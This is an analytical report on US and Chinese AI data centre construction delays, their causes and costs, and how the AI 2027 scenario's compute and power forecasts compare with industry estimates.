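The headline that half of US projects had already been delayed or cancelled was wrong when it appeared in April, because most of the year's deadlines had not passed. Sightline's original forecast, which implies that 50 to 70 percent of announced capacity will open within the year, is more plausible. Goldman Sachs' figure of 60 percent is in the middle of that range. SemiAnalysis is probably right that most of the capacity that does not open was never close to opening.

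### Nebius and Core Scientific

Two smaller projects that were definitely under way show how a schedule can slip without a dramatic obstacle. Both accounts come from SemiAnalysis, which drew on company statements as well as its own images.

The first 50 MW building at the Nebius site in New Jersey took ten or eleven months instead of the planned four. The developer's targets in March 2025 were 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. In June the company postponed the first delivery to August. In September an executive said the whole building was about to be delivered, but satellite images that month showed crews installing only enough chillers for half of it.

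The first 25 MW, half the building's capacity, arrived in about October 2025, three months late. The rest arrived in January or February 2026, four or five months late. Together, these delays are equivalent to losing the whole building for three and a half to four months.

A count at the end of December would make the project look much worse, because Nebius then had about 25 MW running out of the 100 MW it had promised. Knuhtsen and colleagues blame the missed dates partly on an inexperienced developer's original plan.

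Core Scientific, which used to specialise in cryptocurrency mining, was preparing data centres for the cloud company CoreWeave, including one in Denton, Texas. In late 2024 it planned to start delivering capacity by mid-2025. A few months later it reported permitting problems, which it said it had resolved, and design changes to accommodate a new generation of Nvidia chips. It then promised 250 MW by the end of 2025.

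In mid-2025 the company blamed weather and construction for further delays. Knuhtsen and colleagues also suspect that a transformer exploded. On 29 October several buildings in Denton still had no chillers, so Knuhtsen's team concluded that Core Scientific would miss its year-end target.

Its customer, CoreWeave, could absorb some of the damage because it rents from several developers. The 250 MW was about 15 percent of the 1.7 GW of active power that CoreWeave expected to have by the end of 2026. A smaller customer with only one site would have had nowhere else to put its chips.

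### Why finished projects look fast

Average build times usually come from projects that opened or looked likely to. Projects that stall have no finishing date, so the average leaves them out. This selection bias makes construction look faster than it is.

Suppose developers start ten campuses in January 2024. Six open after 18 months, two open after 30 months and two never open. An analyst who averages the finished sites at the end of 2025 will report a build time of 18 months. A year later the average will be 21 months, and it will still leave out the two campuses that never opened. It would be more useful to know that only six of the ten opened within two years.

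The problem is worse when the industry is growing quickly, because many projects are then recent, and the only recent projects that have finished are the fast ones.

SynMax says its finding covers only projects that break ground. Nearly 600 projects totalling more than 30 GW were originally announced for 2026, but by April SynMax thought only about 200 of them, with around 10 GW, were likely to open that year. A planner who applies SynMax's build times to all 30 GW will therefore expect far too much capacity.

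Epoch AI's database has a similar bias. It includes a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of being finished. It also covers only an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

Counts based on announcements have the opposite bias, because they include projects that nobody was ready to build. They can also make companies that share more information look worse. The developer QTS publishes the status of its sites, so Sightline could see that about a quarter of QTS's nearly 5 GW pipeline was still under construction after the promised date. Amazon and Meta do not share their timelines, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026), which makes their delays harder to find. Wang thinks delays are worst among smaller and newer companies. That may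 well be true, but it is harder to check without the largest companies' timelines.

### Who sells the numbers

Most of these trackers sell their data, and their findings often also serve as advertising. In April SynMax told planners that data centres were being built five months faster than the planners assumed. Two months later it was promoting its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) to investors. Both claims can be true, and each gives its audience a reason to buy satellite data.

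Sightline used its forecast to launch a newsletter. After becoming Currence, the company introduced a product that tracks which data centre projects are real. It said at the time that roughly half of announced US capacity will never be built, according to *The IPO boom is back, baby!* in its own newsletter, CTVC. This claim is much broader than the February forecast, which covered only openings in 2026.

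None of this means the figures are wrong. Epoch AI also sells research and advice, but it publishes its list of sites for free, so anyone can see that several of its gigawatt dates were too early. Outsiders have to take SemiAnalysis's 1 percent revision largely on trust because its project list is behind a paywall.

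## What the cases share, and a check of AI 2027 against them

Databases of build times show how late data centres are, but rarely why. The reasons are reasonably clear for the projects and restrictions below. The months lost are the delay past the developer's planned date or, in Dublin, the time a new applicant had to wait.

| Case | Limit that bound | Months lost | What happened to the capacity | Way round |
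|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | power supply | 5 for the full gigawatt | late | gas turbines without an air permit |
| Stargate, Abilene | indoor work, probably electrical | 4–5 for the last two buildings | late | travelling crews on high pay |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | gas pipeline | about 6 | late | possibly gas by truck |
| Texas pause | final grid approval | up to 4.5 | late | provisional places for sites due in early 2027 |
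| Dublin | grid capacity | about 72 | some moved abroad, amount unknown | sites with older contracts; other countries |
| Digital Gateway, Virginia | zoning | project ended | lost at that site, but not before 2028 | land elsewhere |
| Project Blue, Tucson | city water | 5–12 | late | air cooling and wells |
| Local moratoriums | zoning and permits | varies | 2.3 GW late, out of 21 GW | spare sites |
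| Portsmouth, Ohio | federal wetlands permit | none yet against the 2028 date | not yet built | starting on land that needs no permit |

These cases are unusual, so an average of the months lost would mean little. But they suggest that a project's stage matters more than the kind of obstacle. Developers who were building, or about to build, mostly lost a year or less and kept their capacity. The developers in Dublin and Prince William County who lost the most had no grid contract or no valid zoning. A company with billions of dollars of equipment on order will pay for almost any workaround, while one with only an option on land can walk away.

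Energy caused most of the delays. xAI, Oracle and the developers in Texas could all put up buildings faster than they could get power or permission to use it. Even the dispute over water in Tucson ended with a developer using more electricity. A labour shortage appears only in the Abilene case, where the campus filled its crews and local house builders were left short of workers.

Developers could usually buy a substitute for what they lacked, such as turbines instead of a grid connection, fuel cells instead of turbines, or fans instead of water. Prince William County was an exception, because nothing could replace a valid rezoning. Texas has been a partial exception since September, when its freeze on air permits ruled out on-site power as well.

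The substitutes are scarce too. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports, based on satellite tracking, that many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage because of technical and financial hurdles.

### China has the electricity but not the chips

*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026), by contrast, describes a vast expansion of China's electricity supply that could help the country narrow the gap with the US. Delays in the US might also help China. *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (DIGITIMES, 2026) points to slow grid connections and environmental reviews, and to new uncertainty in Texas after Hinojosa's election.

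But electricity is only useful to an AI company that has chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Its owner, Huawei, is also China's biggest designer of AI chips. Crews demolished villages to make room for the campus, and nothing in the study suggests that the site is short of land or power.

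Cottier and Bye estimate that the three AI buildings already running hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Together these have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so Huawei would need about 1.5 million 910Cs to match Colossus 2. It had sold 907,000 by the end of March 2026, which would have fallen well short even if all of them had gone into a single site.

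Huawei's chips also need more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the campus uses 170 megawatts of IT power, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's computers averaged about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, based on figures from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The Horinger campus wasn't built especially fast. Crews began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later, compared with about 16 months at Abilene. Later buildings took about two years each from the start of the shell. By August 2026, after 34 months, Horinger had 170 MW running, while Abilene reached an estimated 824 MW in about 30 months. This is weak evidence about how fast China could build, because Huawei had little reason to hurry if it didn't have the chips to fill the halls.

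The shortage should last for some years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, but that the timetable depends on how many Huawei can make.

*AI 2027* gets this right in its story about the Tianwan nuclear plant, where the power is ready before the chips. The speed of the buildout is harder to believe, because the fictional zone draws 2 GW by February 2027. At Horinger's efficiency, that would take about 900,000 Huawei 910C chips, almost exactly the number Huawei had sold by March 2026. Dean assumes China also smuggles in many foreign chips, which would make the zone easier to fill.

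A late permit in China therefore probably reduces computing power only a little, because developers there have to wait for chips anyway. In the US, where companies can buy far more chips, the same delay is more likely to leave some of them idle.

### When work had to start

*AI 2027* needs 62 GW of AI data centres worldwide by December 2027, including 33 GW added that year. How late construction can start depends on how long a site takes to build.

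| Type of build | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest in Epoch AI's range | 12 months | December 2026 |
| Average with on-site power | 13 months | November 2026 |
| Typical site of a gigawatt or more | 24 months | December 2025 |
| Average with grid power | 25 months | November 2025 |
| Slowest in Epoch AI's range | 3.6 years | about May 2024 |
| Counting from land purchase | 3–4 years | December 2023 to December 2024 |

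AI 2027 came out in April 2025. For its forecast to hold, developers had to have started building the slowest sites at least 11 months earlier, and they had to start building typical gigawatt sites within the next eight months. Readers could have begun checking the forecast as soon as it was published by counting construction sites.

Using December as the deadline is also lenient, because the scenario requires many of the computers earlier. AI systems take over coding in March 2027, and Dean projects that the leading company will use an average of 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027 and 15 million in the fourth. A site that takes 24 months to build and opens in March 2027 would have had to break ground in March 2025, the month before AI 2027 was published.

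Nearly all the dates in the table have passed. A developer starting today could still open by the end of 2027, but only by matching the fastest builds or converting an existing building, as xAI did. Epoch AI puts the usual time from finished roof to first operation at 150 days, so the roofs would have to be finished by about 3 August 2027.

AI 2027 requires enough developers to have started building in time. SemiAnalysis expects the world to add more than 50 GW of data centre capacity in 2027, and says that about three quarters of the capacity due that year in the 20 largest states is already under construction. On those figures, enough developers have started. BloombergNEF counts just over 23 GW under construction worldwide, which would leave the scenario 10 GW short unless fast builds made up the difference. These counts may include data centres that aren't for AI, which would make the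 requirement harder to meet.

### How many workers it takes

If each project takes two years, adding 33 GW a year requires at most about 275,000 workers at a time, based on Abilene's peak of roughly 4,200 workers per gigawatt. Using Abilene's estimated average of 3,000 per gigawatt, the total is about 198,000.

Dean places four fifths of the capacity in the US. That implies 160,000 to 220,000 American workers, or 2 to 3 percent of the country's construction workforce. If 30 percent of them are electricians, that is 48,000 to 67,000 people, or 6 to 8 percent of the country's electricians.

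Those shares look manageable, but the growth is harder to manage. The table shows the workers needed for all the capacity due in the following two years, at the average of 3,000 workers per gigawatt. The last row is based on the assumption that the world adds as much capacity in 2028 as in 2027.

| Start of | Capacity under construction | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 GW | 60,000 |
| 2026 | 47 GW | 141,000 |
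| 2027 | 66 GW | 198,000 |

The workforce more than triples in two years, much faster than apprentices can qualify, so most of the extra workers would have to come from other kinds of construction, as some did at Abilene.

The shortage would be worst where sites cluster. If Texas hosted a quarter of the American additions in 2027, its data centres would need about 12,000 electricians, or one in six of those working in the state.

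Labour therefore doesn't rule out the scenario's total, but it could easily delay sites in the busiest regions.

### The scenario and the real figures so far

Dean's forecast can now be compared with two years of outcomes. The comparison below uses power for the whole facility where the sources allow it.

| | *AI 2027* | Estimate or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| World AI computing, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, perhaps 12–16 million running |
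| World AI power, end of 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW |
| World AI power, end of 2026 | 29 GW | no comparable estimate yet |
| Leading company, end of 2025 | 2 GW | OpenAI: 1.9 GW |
| Leading company, end of 2026 | at least 4 GW | OpenAI: 5–6 GW |
| Leading company, end of 2027 | 10 GW | OpenAI: "low double-digit" GW |

#### The world total

The real world appears to have used twice the scenario's electricity in 2025, but it didn't have twice the computing power. The chips needed only 11.8 GW of the total, according to a Stanford report covered by Business Today (2026). Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to allow for networking, cooling, power distribution and other equipment.

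Dividing 30 GW by the 20 million H100-equivalents sold gives 1,500 watts each. Dean's figures for the same date give about 830 watts, which is probably too low, since xAI's first cluster used about 1,400 watts per H100 before cooling. The scenario's estimate of computing power was therefore about right, but its estimates of the electricity and buildings needed to run it were too low.

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year while its electricity use tripled, so the watts needed per H100-equivalent fell by a quarter each year. If the world average falls as fast, the scenario's 100 million H100-equivalents will need about 84 GW in December 2027 instead of 62 GW. Developers would have to add 54 GW across 2026 and 2027, compared with 47 GW in Dean's forecast. The required additions rise by less than the total because the world started from a higher base.

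The 30 GW also includes chips that companies had bought but not yet switched on. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months after sale, and 12 million if it takes six. At 1,500 watts each, these chips would need 18 to 24 GW, still more than Dean's 15 GW.

Epoch AI (2026) says only that AI uses tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. But the estimate for late 2025 had already reached the scenario's figure for the end of 2026. To reach the scenario's 40 million H100-equivalents by then, the stock would have to double in a year, and Epoch AI expects it to grow two- to threefold.

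#### The leading company

OpenAI is close to the scenario's path too. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Dean expected the leader to have about 1.6 million at that point, or 9 percent of 18 million. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, more than the scenario's minimum for a single leader.

OpenAI's forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 is an internal plan, so it deserves less weight than a count of finished sites. Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example of what that forecast could mean. Reaching 12 GW would require growth of about 2.5-fold a year, slower than the threefold growth OpenAI managed in 2024 and 2025.

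Much of this capacity will have to come from other companies' sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projects that the whole Stargate programme will pass 9 GW only by 2029. OpenAI also rents from Microsoft, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google, and a count that leaves them out can be far too low. An automated forecast by FutureSearch (2026) mostly counts Stargate sites, so it gives OpenAI only 2.2 GW at the end of 2027, barely more than the company reported two years earlier.

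The leader also can't put its computers in one place. Epoch AI projects that the largest AI data centre in December 2027 will be Colossus 2, with 1.5 GW of IT power. It would draw about 2 GW including cooling, so a company with 10 GW would need about five sites of that size, or eight like Abilene.

#### Progress in AI itself

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that computing power had grown mostly on schedule, while progress across all the quantitative predictions ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. A shortage of data centres is therefore unlikely to explain why progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario predicted.

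The publishers also expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. To account for this, they moved the period when AI advances from automating coding to superintelligence, originally 2027, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A later date makes construction easier, because a two-year build that opens in mid-2030 can start in mid-2028. But it also exposes more sites to the state pauses and local rules that will matter most from 2028.

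### What a month's delay costs

Dean expects the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year. If all of its new capacity arrives late, the share it has on a given date is:

share of planned computing power = 3.4^(−months late ÷ 12)

For the world as a whole, the growth rate is 2.25 instead of 3.4.

| Everything late by | Leading company has | World has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90% of plan | 93% of plan |
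| 3 months | 74% (1.36 times less) | 82% |
| 6 months | 54% (1.84 times less) | 67% |
| 12 months | 29% | 44% |

A month's delay thus leaves the leader with about a tenth less computing power. The same delay hurts a fast-growing company more than a slow-growing one, because more of its planned capacity is new.

But a company's projects rarely all run late at once. The last two buildings at Abilene, which make up about 5 percent of the power forecasters expect OpenAI to have at the end of 2026, were more than four months late. OpenAI lost about as much computing power as if all its new capacity had been two weeks late.

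Delays across the industry are more serious. Goldman Sachs expects about 60 percent of the capacity due in the coming year to open on time. If 40 percent of the leader's additions were three to six months late, the company would have 11 to 18 percent less computing power than planned, the same shortfall as if all its additions were one or two months late.

A forecaster should subtract for delays only when working from plans or announcements. A growth rate measured from finished sites already includes the usual delays, so subtracting for them would count them twice. A forecast based on that rate needs adjusting only if delays get longer.

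#### Why AI progress slips by less

If AI progress depended only on computing power, a three-month delay in all new capacity would delay each new AI system by three months. In practice, researchers keep finding better methods while they wait for new capacity, so the delay to AI systems should usually be shorter.

A company can also rent computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. A three-month delay would have left OpenAI about 450,000 H100-equivalents short, or 3 percent of what was running worldwide. Anthropic has since rented part of xAI's Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

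Renting computing power gets harder if the scenario comes true. Dean projects that by the end of 2027 the five largest American developers will have 65 percent of the world's computing power and China another 12 percent. To cover a three-month delay, the leading developer would have to rent about a quarter of the rest.

The leading company could also move computers from one job to another. In Dean's forecast, it uses 28 percent of its computing power to serve customers in 2026. Diverting nearly all of that could cover a three-month delay, but the company would lose a huge amount of revenue. By late 2027 serving customers takes only 13 percent, so diverting it would cover half the gap.

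Running the AI systems that do research takes only 6 percent of the company's compute, which the company would presumably protect. Experiments take 35 percent by then, and Dean expects them to become an increasingly important bottleneck. A late data centre would probably slow the scenario most by limiting these experiments.

The AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. AI systems still improved for the rest of the year, so progress evidently didn't have to wait for one enormous new campus. The group says most of its uncertainty about timelines comes from not knowing how capable an AI system a given amount of computing power will produce. An error in that estimate could easily change the timeline more than a few months of construction delay would.

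### What a scenario writer should state

A scenario writer could make the construction behind a date much easier to check by adding four things. For the leading company in *AI 2027*, which goes from about 4 GW to 10 GW during 2027, they might look like this:

- **Start dates.** Typical gigawatt sites that open in December 2027 broke ground by December 2025, and average sites with on-site power by November 2026. Sites needed for the events of March 2027 started nine months earlier in each case.
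- **Workers.** Adding 6 GW a year takes about 36,000 construction workers on average, or 50,000 if every site is at its peak. The writer should say which regions they work in and what they would otherwise be building.
- **Sites with power.** The company needs about eight campuses the size of Abilene. The writer should say how many already have power, how many have a dated grid connection or a gas contract with equipment on order, and how many are only announced. Capacity rented from other companies should be listed separately.
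- **A range for slippage.** Colossus 2 and Abilene reached a gigawatt about four months later than Epoch AI had forecast. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Amazon's campus at New Carlisle passed a gigawatt in February or March 2026, one or two months late. Three to six months is therefore a reasonable allowance for a late site that is already well advanced.

If 40 percent of the company's additions slip by that much, it ends 2027 with 8.5 to 9.2 GW instead of 10. If all of them are six months late, it ends the year with 6.3 GW. The same delays would reduce a 12 GW plan for OpenAI to 10.2 to 11 GW, or to 7.6 GW if all the additions are six months late.
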